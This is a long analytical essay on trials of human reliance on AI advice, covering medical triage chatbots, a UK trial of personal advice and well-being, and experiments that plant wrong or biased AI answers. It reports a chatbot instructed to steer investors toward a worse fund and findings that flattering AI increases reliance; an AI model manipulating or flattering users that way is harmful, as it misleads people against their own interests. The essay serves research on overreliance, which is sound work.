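The Oxford trial doesn't show that chatbots are worse than no help, because no group had to rely on its own knowledge. If participants would have named relevant conditions 20% of the time unaided, the chatbots helped, but searching helped more. If they would have done so 47% of the time, searching added nothing and the chatbots did harm. By contrast, *Consulting Dr. Google*, an experiment on mental health information, randomly assigned people to answer questions about a described case either from their own knowledge or after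 searching online.

The researchers' own summaries go beyond what this control group can support. Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026), in the university's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, call chatbots "less helpful than search engines". But people in the control group chose their own sources, and those who searched may have differed from those who didn't. A shorter summary on the university's website says readers are better off using online searches or their own judgment. The trial never tested people's own judgment separately, and it found no difference between the groups in choosing the level of care.

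The scenarios may also have suited search engines. Bean and colleagues drafted them from national clinical guidelines and chose common illnesses with symptoms that are easy to describe in ordinary words. Searching for a few of those words could lead straight to an NHS page about the illness. The researchers accept that the results might differ for rare illnesses or unusual symptoms.

A few people in the control group relied on a chatbot to some extent. The researchers kept everyone in their assigned group, so this probably made the measured difference a little smaller. AI use in the control group would be a bigger problem if the trial were repeated today. AI summaries in search results were still limited in 2024, but a control group free to use its normal sources would now see many more of them, and some of its members would go straight to a chatbot. The trial would then compare one way of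 using AI with another. To repeat the 2024 comparison, researchers would have to switch those features off, and the control group would no longer be using its usual sources.

### Old models, invented cases and healthy participants

All three models are now old, and newer ones know more medicine. The extra knowledge can't help much with naming conditions, since the old models alone already did this correctly in 94.9% of cases. It could help with choosing the level of care, which they got right in only 56.3%. Newer models might also ask better questions and explain their advice more clearly, but exam scores wouldn't measure that.

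Newer systems have had mixed results in tests of whether they recommend the right level of care for written cases. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's health product on 60 cases with four possible levels of urgency. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home.

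The way the researchers asked the questions may explain some of those errors. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the same cases in two forms. The models were right 63.6% of the time when they chose from fixed options and 70.1% when the question came in natural language. The Oxford trial used different scenarios, so the rise from 56% in that trial to 70% here doesn't show progress. These tests also had no human users, and the Oxford trial is good evidence that such tests can't replace trials with people.

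The invented cases are harder to assess, because they could bias the results in either direction. Someone with a real stomach ache can press on their stomach to answer a chatbot's question about where it hurts most, while a participant can only check whether the scenario mentions it. But the scenario describes the symptoms in clear words, which real patients have to find for themselves. A great advantage of invented cases is that the researchers know the right answer and can give every group the same problems.

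Participants also weren't ill, and they earned £2.25 each, apparently with no bonus for accuracy. Frightened patients might describe their symptoms more fully, or they might panic and leave out more. Low motivation could explain why everyone did poorly compared with the models alone. It less convincingly explains the gap between chatbot users and the control group, who weren't ill either and earned the same. Low motivation would have to affect chatbot users more, which is possible because describing an illness to a chatbot takes more effort than typing a few words into a search engine.

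### Newer trials with real symptoms

*SymptomAI* deals with two of these objections. Between June 2025 and April 2026, Breda and colleagues recruited 13,917 Fitbit app users who had symptoms of their own and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. The basic version let the user lead, as most chatbots do. Two versions asked the standard questions that doctors are trained to ask, such as when the symptom started and what makes it worse. The other two chose their own questions.

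The chatbot listed possible diagnoses, and the main measure was whether its top five included the diagnosis that the participant reported getting from a clinician. The versions with standard questions included it in 77.5% of cases and those that chose their own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. All four versions were significantly more accurate than the basic version, by about 28% on average.

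This is good evidence that a chatbot can reduce the first loss in the Oxford trial by interviewing the user. It isn't evidence about the second, because the study measured the chatbot's list, not what people concluded from it or did next. The study also had no group without AI. Only 1,228 participants (9%) reported a diagnosis, and some had it before they started, which may have influenced how they described their symptoms.

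People seem willing to answer the extra questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), members of the public valued Wayfinding AI, a Google chatbot that asked for background first, even when this delayed its answer by several messages. But liking a chatbot is a poor guide to how much it helps. In the Oxford trial, people who used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, although they were worse at naming the illness.

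Other recent studies use real patients but have no suitable comparison group. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital in which doctors watched every conversation. The doctors never had to stop a conversation for the safety reasons set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) randomly assigned people with upcoming appointments to one of three versions of a chatbot that differed only in their instructions. This can show which instructions work best, but not whether patients would be better prepared without a chatbot.

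Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, reports that people's plans for seeking care became more appropriate after they used an AI symptom checker. Plans are closer to the outcome that matters, but in a before-and-after comparison some of the change may come from people considering the decision a second time.

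None of these studies compares the final decisions of people who have a newer chatbot with those of people who don't, so they can't show whether the gap has narrowed. A registered trial listed by Syfrah is designed to make such a comparison. Participants read about a common illness and guess, without help, the diagnosis and the care it needs. The researchers then randomly assign them to DeepSeek, a language model from China, or to a search engine. The first guess provides the unaided result that the Oxford trial lacks, and comparison with the search group accounts for any improvement that comes from answering a second time.

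## Personal advice followed in daily life

The Oxford trial used invented patients and questions with right answers. Someone who asks a chatbot how to deal with a difficult boss has a real problem, often with no agreed answer, and may act on the advice days later, when researchers can't watch. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after such conversations. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. About three-quarters of the people who got advice from the chatbot said they had followed it, but a few weeks later they were no happier than people who had chatted about hobbies instead.

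The first version of the paper, from November 2025, covers 2,302 people who talked to GPT-4o. A Japanese news article, *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査* (山下, 2026), gives the main results of a revision with 6,474 people and three models. Another Japanese summary, *AIに人生相談した結果？* (ぱふぅ家のホームページ, 2026), dates the revision to 26 August 2026 and adds some details.

| | First version | Revision |
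|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,302 | 6,474 |
| Models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Advised people who said they followed the advice | 75.6% | 74.6–79.3%, depending on the prompt |
| Control group members who said so | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 16 | 19–24 |
| Advised group's well-being right after the chat | Lower than the control group's | Lower than the control group's |
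| Advised group's well-being after 2–3 weeks | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The revision probably includes the original participants, so it is more an extension of the first trial than an independent replication. Still, the main results don't seem to depend on GPT-4o.

### Eight ways to advise and one to chat

For the first version, Luettgau and colleagues recruited a broadly representative sample of UK adults in July 2025. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about it, for example whether they had trouble sleeping or felt stuck in their career. They were then randomly assigned to one of nine versions of the chatbot for a 20-minute conversation. Eight versions, used by 2,046 people in total, gave advice on the participant's problem. The ninth talked to 256 people about a hobby or interest.

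The eight advice prompts combined three choices:

- Safety: the prompt either told the model briefly to keep the user safe, or added detailed rules, such as checking whether a suggestion might be dangerous for this person and referring them to an expert where necessary.
- Actionability: the model either advised as a good friend would, or acted like a skilled counsellor and suggested specific steps. "Avoid coffee in the hours before bed" is specific, while "work less" is not.
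- Personalisation: the model either knew only the issue and the participant's answer to a question about it, or also had personal details such as age and questionnaire scores.

Combining the choices allowed larger comparisons. To test personalisation, the researchers could compare the roughly 1,000 people whose chatbot had personal details with the 1,000 whose chatbot didn't, because the other two choices were evenly spread across both groups. Comparing two single prompts would have used only about 256 people per group.

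Participants filled in well-being questionnaires before the chat, right after it and two to three weeks later, when they also reported whether they had followed the advice. About 95% came back for this last session, and there was no sign that dropout differed between groups, so dropout is much less of a worry than in the kitchen game.

The advice was somewhat safer than an ordinary chatbot's because a separate AI model checked every message, and the system replaced any judged harmful before the participant saw it. When the researchers read the flagged messages in the first version, they found potentially harmful advice in 0.09% of all messages, which would have reached 22 people without the filter. In the revision, the figures were 0.33% and 73 people. These counts exclude any harmful advice the filter missed.

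### What the hobby chats control for

The hobby group is an active control, so if the advised group had ended up happier, the researchers could have ruled out the chatbot's novelty and friendly attention as causes.

In the first version, about 6–8% of participants later showed a meaningful worsening of depression or anxiety symptoms, or moved into the range that suggests a clinical problem. The advice probably didn't cause this, because the rates were much the same among people who had talked about hobbies. Without that control group, the results might have been mistaken for evidence that AI advice damages users' mental health.

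The hobby chats differed from the advice chats in several ways, though. The advised group spent 20 minutes discussing something that was bothering them with a chatbot prompted to act as an expert. The control group discussed something they enjoyed with a chatbot that had almost no instructions. If one group felt better afterwards, the reason could be the topic, the chatbot's manner or the advice. Adding a group that discussed its problems with a chatbot that only listened would have isolated the effect of the advice.

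The control group also received advice. The hobby chatbot wasn't instructed to advise, but it made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, and most people said they had acted on them. The trial therefore compares a lot of advice about a problem with less advice about a hobby.

### Why the gap is not excess compliance

Excess compliance is the difference between the share of people who do something when advised to and the share who do it unprompted. Subtracting 59.5% from 75.6% doesn't measure this, because the two groups received different advice. The 59.5% includes people who tried a new recipe or a different brand of paint, so it is no guide to how many poor sleepers would have given up evening coffee anyway. Some might have done so because they had just answered 16 questions about their health.

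The researchers could have measured the effect of seeing a recommendation by having the chatbot write one for each participant, showing it to a random half, and later asking both halves whether they had done what it recommended. The difference between the halves could be much smaller than 75.6 percentage points.

In the control group, nearly six in ten people said they had followed advice from a casual chat about a hobby, which shows how easily people say yes to this question. Either hobby tips are very easy to act on, or people who report "following the advice" mean something undemanding by it.

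### What self-report can hide

A 20-minute chat can contain a dozen suggestions, so participants who truthfully say they followed the advice may have tried one suggestion once or reorganised their lives around the advice. Participants may also forget what the chatbot recommended, or claim to have followed it because they think the researchers hope they did.

If some people who did nothing say that they followed the advice, the size of the error depends on how many there are in each group. Let $c$ be the share who really followed it, and $r$ the share of the others who say they did. Then

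$$\text{reported compliance}=c+(1-c)\,r$$

If $r$ is 0.3 in both groups, the true rates are about 65% for the advised group and 42% for the control group, a gap of 23 points instead of 16. Exaggeration that is equally common in both groups therefore makes the gap look too small. But people may find it more embarrassing to admit ignoring advice about their drinking than advice about watercolour painting. If $r$ is 0.4 in the advised group and zero in the control group, the true rate is about 59% in both.

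Self-report can also miss influence. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 140,000 messages that 52 people had sent to chatbots, and found that people were often unaware of how much they relied on AI for personal judgements and decisions. Advisers can also have less influence than people's opinion of them suggests. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants trusted AI advisers more than human ones, but donated about the same amount with either or with no advice.

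The rates by topic also cast doubt on the headline figure. In the first version, 73.0% of people who discussed health followed the advice, compared with 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers. All three rates are below the overall 75.6%, although these topics account for most of the conversations. The revision has the same mismatch, with rates of 61–71% by topic but at least 74.6% for every prompt. The percentages probably exclude different people, such as those who didn't think they had received any advice. Luettgau and colleagues don't explain the difference, so "about 70%" may be as good a summary as "about 75%".

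A more worrying claim is that people don't rely less on AI when more is at stake. In the first version, over 60% of people whose chatbot gave high-stakes advice said they had followed it, and in the revision over 65% did. Luettgau and colleagues conclude from this that developers need strong safeguards.

But GPT-4o rated the stakes of only the most important suggestion in each conversation, while participants could report following any suggestion. If a chatbot suggested changing career and updating a CV, a person who only updated the CV could count as having followed high-stakes advice. The estimates also allow for people being somewhat more cautious when the stakes are higher, and in the revision they followed advice slightly less often on more important matters. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites another experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when its reasons were bad,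 so people do reject some AI advice.

### A small effect of personalisation

Of the three choices in the prompts, only personalisation clearly changed how many people said they followed the advice. The rate was 73.6% when the chatbot had no personal details and 77.7% when it had them. Both groups discussed their own problems and answered the same question about following advice, so this comparison is less confounded than the one with the hobby group.

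The effect is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 8 percentage points, and the researchers tested seven effects of the prompts and their combinations. If the prompts had no real effect, seven independent tests would still have about a 30% chance of producing at least one interval that excludes zero.

The personalised chatbots made suggestions about as often as the others, so the effect, if it is real, doesn't come from giving more advice. Perhaps their suggestions fitted people's circumstances better. Luettgau and colleagues think the effect could be larger in ordinary use, where a chatbot may remember hundreds of earlier conversations instead of a few questionnaire answers. *Tailored to you* follows up with a study of personalised models over time.

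The researchers also found that younger people, religious people and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice. They didn't randomise these traits, so the reason may be that these people brought problems that were easier to act on.

### Well-being over time and between groups

In the first version, Luettgau and colleagues combined 90 questionnaire items on mood, physical symptoms, work and social life into one well-being score. They then compared how much each group's score had changed since before the chat:

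$$(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{advised}}-(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{control}}$$

Right after the chat, this difference was −0.09 (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). Two to three weeks later it was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04). If one unit is about a standard deviation, as is usual for such scores, even the top of the later interval is a tiny benefit, too small to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. So a single advice session was almost certainly not much better than a hobby chat for general well-being.

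Talking about a problem cheered people up less than talking about a hobby did, but it didn't make the average person feel worse than before. In the revision, according to ぱふぅ家のホームページ, both groups felt better right after the chat and then returned to where they had started. The early result, a difference of −0.09, could mean that the advised group got worse by 0.09 while the hobby group stayed the same, or that the advised group improved by 0.06 and the hobby group by 0.15. Luettgau and colleagues write in their abstract that personal advice "temporarily reduced well-being", which suggests the first reading, but write later in the paper that the conversations temporarily improved well-being.

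### What a group without a conversation would have added

The conversations may have had a lasting effect even though scores returned to their starting point, because nobody knows how people would have felt without a conversation. If the average score would otherwise have fallen by 0.1 over those weeks, perhaps because of bad news or bad weather, both groups benefited by 0.1. If it would have risen by 0.1, both conversations did harm. The difference between the groups would be about zero in either case.

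The boost right after the chat has the same problem. People may have enjoyed talking to the chatbot, or answered more cheerfully because they were filling in the same questionnaires for the second time that day.

The claim in the paper's title that following the advice "does not improve their well-being" is therefore too broad. The trial supports only the claim that discussing a problem with the chatbot was no better for well-being than discussing a hobby. For someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot about a bad relationship, the more natural alternative is to ask a friend or do nothing.

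A trial of a well-being app called Flourish had a waiting-list group, which the British trial lacked. Researchers gave 486 American undergraduates either the AI app for six weeks or a place on the waiting list, according to Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health* (2025). *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) compares all students as assigned, however little they used the app, and reports an improvement in emotional well-being, mainly in positive feelings. This doesn't contradict the British trial, since the app was designed for well-being and students had it for weeks. Some of the gain might also have come from any pleasant activity or from the students' own expectations, a possibility that the British trial addressed with its hobby group but the Flourish trial did not.

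In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI for three weeks or were in a control group without AI. A similar trial of ordinary advice could show whether talking to a chatbot has any effect and whether the kind of conversation makes a difference.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group and spent more time with other people, even though most participants had mainly used AI for practical tasks. Some said they had asked other people for help instead. One 20-minute chat is unlikely to replace much human company, but if it did, it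 would do so in both the advice group and the hobby group, so comparing them would not reveal the effect.

### Why followers can't be compared with non-followers

The advice may have helped the people who followed it, while those who ignored it lowered the average. The first version appears to support this, because followers' well-being improved more than non-followers'. The table shows by how much, with 95% intervals in brackets.

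| Group | Right after the chat | 2–3 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Advised | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| Control (hobbies) | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

The same pattern appears in the control group, where the followers had only taken tips about their hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people already motivated to change their lives may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. People who like to please researchers might also report both. The study randomly assigned participants to talk about a problem or a hobby, but participants chose for themselves whether to follow the advice.

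The first column is even stronger evidence of selection. Right after the chat, before anyone had time to follow the advice, the people who later said they followed it had already improved more than the rest, so following it can't have caused this early difference. The early difference is nearly half of the later one in the advised group and about three-quarters in the control group. Perhaps people who enjoyed the conversation left in a better mood and were then more willing to act on the advice.

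The measure of whether participants thought the advice helped has a simpler flaw. The researchers asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?", which makes little sense to someone who followed no advice. In both groups, followers' answers were about one point higher on a five-point scale than non-followers', but a low rating from a non-follower is almost no evidence of whether the advice would have worked.

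None of this proves that following the advice is useless. Suppose it really does raise well-being by 0.11. The advised group had 16 more followers per 100 people than the control group, which would raise its average by only

$$0.16\times 0.11\approx 0.02$$

The interval for the difference between the groups, from −0.07 to 0.04, easily includes that value, and it also includes zero. The trial precisely estimates the average effect of being assigned to one conversation or the other, but it can't show whether acting on advice benefits people. Paying randomly chosen people to follow the advice, as in the kitchen game, would avoid comparing self-selected groups.

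### Whether good advice makes people happier

Well-being is a reasonable outcome to measure, since people usually ask for advice to improve their lives. It also gives researchers a common scale for problems as different as insomnia and unemployment, and could reveal harm that a satisfied user wouldn't mention.

But good advice can make people feel worse for a while. One of the trial's health questions asked whether participants smoked or vaped and would like to give up. Someone who took a chatbot's advice to stop could well be irritable and sleeping badly three weeks later, which would count against the advice. Advice to leave a bad relationship or see a doctor about a worrying symptom can also make people feel worse at first, and career advice may take a year to help.

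Bad advice can also feel good. In an exploratory analysis of the first version, which didn't randomise flattery, people were more likely to follow the advice when the chatbot flattered them more. In the three-week trial, which did, people with the flattering AI became more inclined to seek its advice, relative to that of close friends and family, than people with the neutral AI. The shift was 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, and the researchers link it to feeling understood, not to greater certainty. A developer who judged advice by how users felt afterwards might reward flattery.

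The well-being score was also too broad to measure the effect of a single conversation well. A person who settled a dispute with a manager might change their answers to only a few of the 90 items. The scores were very stable, with correlations of at least 0.89 between sessions, so the trial could easily have missed a real improvement in the particular problem a person had raised.

Expert ratings of the advice would avoid some of these difficulties, but experts disagree too. To build their safety filter, Luettgau and colleagues had professionals rate thousands of pieces of advice for harmfulness. Their agreement was 0.35 for medical advice and only 0.11 for mental health advice, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

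Some people would also object to advice that made them happier by making their decisions for them. After seeing an analysis of their own chatbot use, participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues were dissatisfied with how they had relied on AI for personal questions. A well-being score might not reflect that dissatisfaction, particularly in people who hadn't noticed how they were relying on AI.

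The most useful extra measure would probably have been how participants' problems changed. According to the paper, everyone chose a topic and answered questions about it before the random assignment, including those who then talked about hobbies. The researchers could therefore have asked both groups a few weeks later whether they were sleeping better or had applied for another job. But they asked only the advised group how serious its problems were, and only in the first session.

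## Advice that is deliberately wrong or biased

Personal advice seldom has an agreed right answer, so the British trial couldn't distinguish people who followed good advice from people who would have followed any advice. Researchers can distinguish them by setting a task with a known answer and making some of the advice wrong. If the AI is always right, someone who accepts every suggestion unread gets the same perfect score as someone who checks each one carefully, so their results differ only when a suggestion is wrong.

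*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) proposes controlled studies that plant errors in chatbots' answers. Chatbots write fluently, which makes it hard to tell good writing from correct content.

### Switch rate, overreliance and underreliance

The switch rate is how often people adopt the AI's answer after initially disagreeing with it. Compliance, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the agreement fraction, also counts cases where people had already chosen the AI's answer.

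A high rate of switching to the AI's answer can be good or bad, depending on whether the AI was right. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore defines overreliance as how often people switch when they disagree with the AI and it is wrong, and underreliance as how often they don't switch when they disagree and it is right.

Suppose a person faces 100 cases with two options each. The person would get 60 right alone, and the AI gets 80 right. Only the AI is right in 30 cases, and only the person is right in 10. The person switches to the AI's answer in 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, and keeps any answer that the AI agrees with.

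| Who is right at first | Cases | Right after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | 50 |
| Only the AI | 30 | 18 |
| Only the person | 10 | 6 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 74 |

Starting from the person's own score gives the same total:

$$60+0.6\times 30-0.4\times 10=60+18-4=74$$

The advice helped, but the person would have scored 80 by copying the AI. Overreliance and underreliance were both 40%, but underreliance lost the person 12 correct answers and overreliance only four. Rejecting every bad correction would have raised the score only to 78.

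The person switched in 22 of the 40 disagreements, a switch rate of 55%. The score would have been 82 if all 22 switches had been to correct answers, and 62 if only 12 had been. The switch rate would be the same in both cases, as would compliance, at 82%.

Published figures for overreliance aren't always comparable, because researchers define it differently. Ten of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) used an older definition, which also counts cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake from the start. By that definition, overreliance in the example is 14 out of 20, or 70%, and underreliance is 12 out of 80, or 15%. The narrower definition, which excludes those cases, is better for measuring the influence of advice, since the AI didn't cause a mistake the person had already made. But it can miss some harm, because an AI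 that agrees with a mistake may stop the person from noticing it.

To measure the switch rate, or overreliance and underreliance under their narrower definitions, researchers have to ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, and asking can make people more careful. Researchers can avoid this by comparing people who get bad advice with a control group.

### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

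Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, a working paper from the University of Bayreuth, tested whether a chatbot could steer people towards an inferior investment. Investors received 100 units of income in each of six periods and decided how much of it to put into an index fund each time. They then chose between two providers whose funds followed the same invented index. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value. An investor who put in $x$ units each time would end up with

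$$(x-\text{purchase fee})\times(1-\text{final fee})\times\text{index growth}$$

Index growth is the same for both funds, so only the fees matter. For someone investing 50 units, the fund with the low purchase fee gives 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 before growth, and the other gives 44 × 0.97 = 42.7. For someone investing 100 units, the fund with the low purchase fee gives 89.2 and the other gives 91.2. The two funds are equal at about 67 units. Each investor therefore had one better fund, however the index moved and whatever their attitude to risk.

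The chatbot used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, and was instructed to promote one fund, chosen at random. Investors didn't know about these instructions. When the researchers simply asked the model which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time, so its bad advice came from the instructions rather than from errors about the fees.

The final sample had 3,700 people, of whom 2,300 were investors and the rest played banks or human advisers. The table leaves out the 800 investors who had a human adviser.

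| Group | Investors | Chose the better fund |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 300 | 63.7% |
| Neutral chatbot, promoting the better fund | about 300 | 87.2% |
| Neutral chatbot, promoting the worse fund | about 300 | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, promoting the better fund | about 300 | 90.0% |
| Bank's chatbot, promoting the worse fund | about 300 | 35.2% |

The reported fall from 64% to 34% compares two separate groups. The 64% is for people who had no advice, and the 34% is for people whose neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund. It isn't a before-and-after comparison of the same investors, or a comparison of good advice with bad.

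Random assignment supports the comparison between good and bad advice (87% against 34%) more firmly than the comparison with no advice. Greubel and colleagues ran the main groups one after another on different days, so they didn't randomly assign who had a chatbot. Adjusting for investors' characteristics changes the estimated fall only slightly, from 29 points to 30, so the order of the groups probably didn't matter much.

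The neutral chatbot's two results average about 61%, only three points below the result without advice. A trial that didn't separate good advice from bad would have found that the chatbot made little difference, although it strongly influenced choices in both directions.

The results also suggest that investors could partly tell good advice from bad. Without advice, about 36% would have chosen the worse fund and 64% the better one. Good advice corrected a net 65% of the first group, and bad advice misled a net 46% of the second. The gap between these two rates is about two standard errors, so the evidence is fairly weak.

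The investors without advice also showed little skill. Most picked the fund with the low final fee regardless of how much they had invested, 88% when it was the better fund and 72% when it was the worse one. Someone who always picked that fund would have been right about 60% of the time, almost as often as the group was. But bad advice also misled people whose rule of thumb pointed them to the better fund. Among those who invested 67 units or more, 88% chose correctly without advice, compared with 48% of those advised by a neutral chatbot that promoted the worse fund.

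### Disclosing the bank's interest

Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus depending on their choice. Greubel and colleagues expected this to make them sceptical, but detected no effect. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of investors chose correctly with the disclosure and 34.4% without it. The margin of error is about eight points, so disclosure may have undone some of the 29-point fall, but almost certainly not most of it.

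This disclosure was weak because investors didn't learn which fund would earn the bank its bonus, so they couldn't tell whether to distrust a particular recommendation. The bank's name may also have increased trust while the disclosed interest reduced it. Adding a group that used the bank's chatbot without the disclosure would have separated these effects.

The financial stakes were also small. Under the experiment's payment rule, choosing the worse fund cost an investor no more than about nine pence on average, while the bank could earn £2.50. People might check advice more carefully when choosing a pension, though the fees on a real pension are harder to compare.

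Investors were only slightly less satisfied with bad advice. On a five-point scale, they rated the neutral chatbot 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low ratings could prompt a review of a financial chatbot. A difference this small might show up in the average of many ratings, but it wouldn't identify which customers had chosen badly.

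### Wrong answers about films

Investors in the fund experiment had to choose one of the two funds, but in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let people decline to answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that rarely appear in online text so that StepFun's model Step 3.5 Flash would almost always get them wrong.

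The control groups had no AI. In the first four experiments, people in the AI groups could request the model's answer to each question, and in the last, it appeared automatically. From the second experiment on, the researchers used recorded wrong answers. In the last three, they also randomly assigned some people to gain ten cents for a right answer and lose ten cents for a wrong one, with no gain or loss for "I don't know". The table shows how often people declined to answer.

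| Experiment | People | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

("Paid" here refers to the reward for accuracy. Everyone received a small fee for taking part.)

Three often-repeated figures come from different sets of people. "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% in experiment 1b, which had the largest effect. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9% in the combined unpaid groups from several experiments. Average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in experiment 2, the only one that measured it. The news report *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) gives all three figures together as if they came from one experiment.

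Experiment 2 measured "I don't know" answers, accuracy and confidence in the same people. In its unpaid groups, access to the AI reduced "I don't know" answers from 17% to 1% and accuracy from 28% to 10%, but raised average confidence from 30 to 76. Average confidence was close to accuracy in the control group and far above it in the group with the AI.

In the unpaid groups of experiment 3, the AI raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points, from 40% to 87%. "I don't know" answers fell by 30 points and right answers by 17, so some people must have given up an answer they would otherwise have got right.

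Payment reduced the harm but did not remove it. In experiment 3, people who stood to gain or lose money asked for the AI's answer to 4.5 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.3 for unpaid people. Their accuracy was 16%, compared with 11% for unpaid people. Under the payment rule, the average person with the AI would still have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with three cents for someone without it.

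Two details of the scoring may make the effects look larger. Blank answers and random typing counted as "I don't know", so part of the fall may come from people who wanted to finish quickly and could copy an answer just as easily. The scoring also accepted some very vague answers. For a question about a character's vehicle, "a car" counted as right, but the AI's more specific answer, a Fiat 500, counted as wrong. Neither is likely to explain effects this large, but they make the exact percentages less certain.

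### Harm when the AI is wrong

The film experiments measure how much a wrong answer harms people, not whether AI advice is harmful on average. The average effect also depends on how often the AI is right. If $q$ is the share of its advice that is right, then

$$\text{average effect}=q\times\text{gain when right}-(1-q)\times\text{loss when wrong}$$

In the film experiments, wrong advice lowered accuracy by an estimated 18 percentage points, but the experiments can't show how much correct advice would raise it. If correct advice raised accuracy from 27.5% to 90%, people would do better on average with advice than without it as long as the AI was right more than about 23% of the time.

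That calculation treats a wrong answer as no worse than "I don't know". If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the figures from experiment 3 give a break-even point of about 41%. In medicine, a wrong answer might do far more harm than a right one does good, so the AI would have to be much more reliable to break even.

Newer models might have produced the opposite result on the same questions. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the vehicle question wrong but were often right on the other five.

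The researchers used wrong advice because following an AI is usually rational, so people who often accept good advice may not be showing poor judgement. They argue that accepting mostly wrong advice can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The tool was indeed unreliable, but participants had little way of knowing that. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right could reasonably expect it to know the colour of a football shirt.

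Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when advice is usually correct. These answers might fall just as much, because people are even more willing to rely on a good adviser. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to an AI that is right on 20%, 50% or 90% of the questions, and letting them see how well it does on a few practice questions first.

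### Requiring written reasons

*To Trust or to Think* tried to reduce overreliance by making people think before they accepted a suggestion. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested a version of this idea in a data science course at an American university. Students spent 20 minutes writing a short research proposal. GPT-4.1 then generated eight suggestions for improving each proposal, four sound and four deliberately flawed. The flawed suggestions included an invented or misused theory with fictitious references and an irrelevant source of data.

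In the main comparison, the researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion, and 64 to also write a brief reason each time. Students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% in the other group. They also accepted slightly more of the sound ones (86% against 81%), though that difference could be due to chance. Requiring reasons seems to have reduced overreliance without increasing underreliance.

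Making students decide on each suggestion separately may not be enough to stop them accepting every one. Among students who did this without giving reasons, 31% accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 32% of those who could accept everything with one choice. Among students who also gave written reasons, 16% accepted all eight, although the difference from the group that only made separate decisions isn't quite statistically significant.

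Many of the reasons students gave were shallow, such as "stronger evidence" or "worth adding". Of those who rejected the false theory, 24 said it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of these gave no other reason. Only 14 of those who rejected it mentioned that it might be factually wrong. An invented theory that supported their argument might have fooled more of them.

Tao and colleagues can't tell whether students benefited from the reasoning itself or from taking more time. Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the median decision time was about five minutes with written reasons and two minutes without. Being asked for a reason may also have hinted that something was wrong, but general suspicion should have led students to reject more of the sound suggestions too, and they didn't reject more of them.

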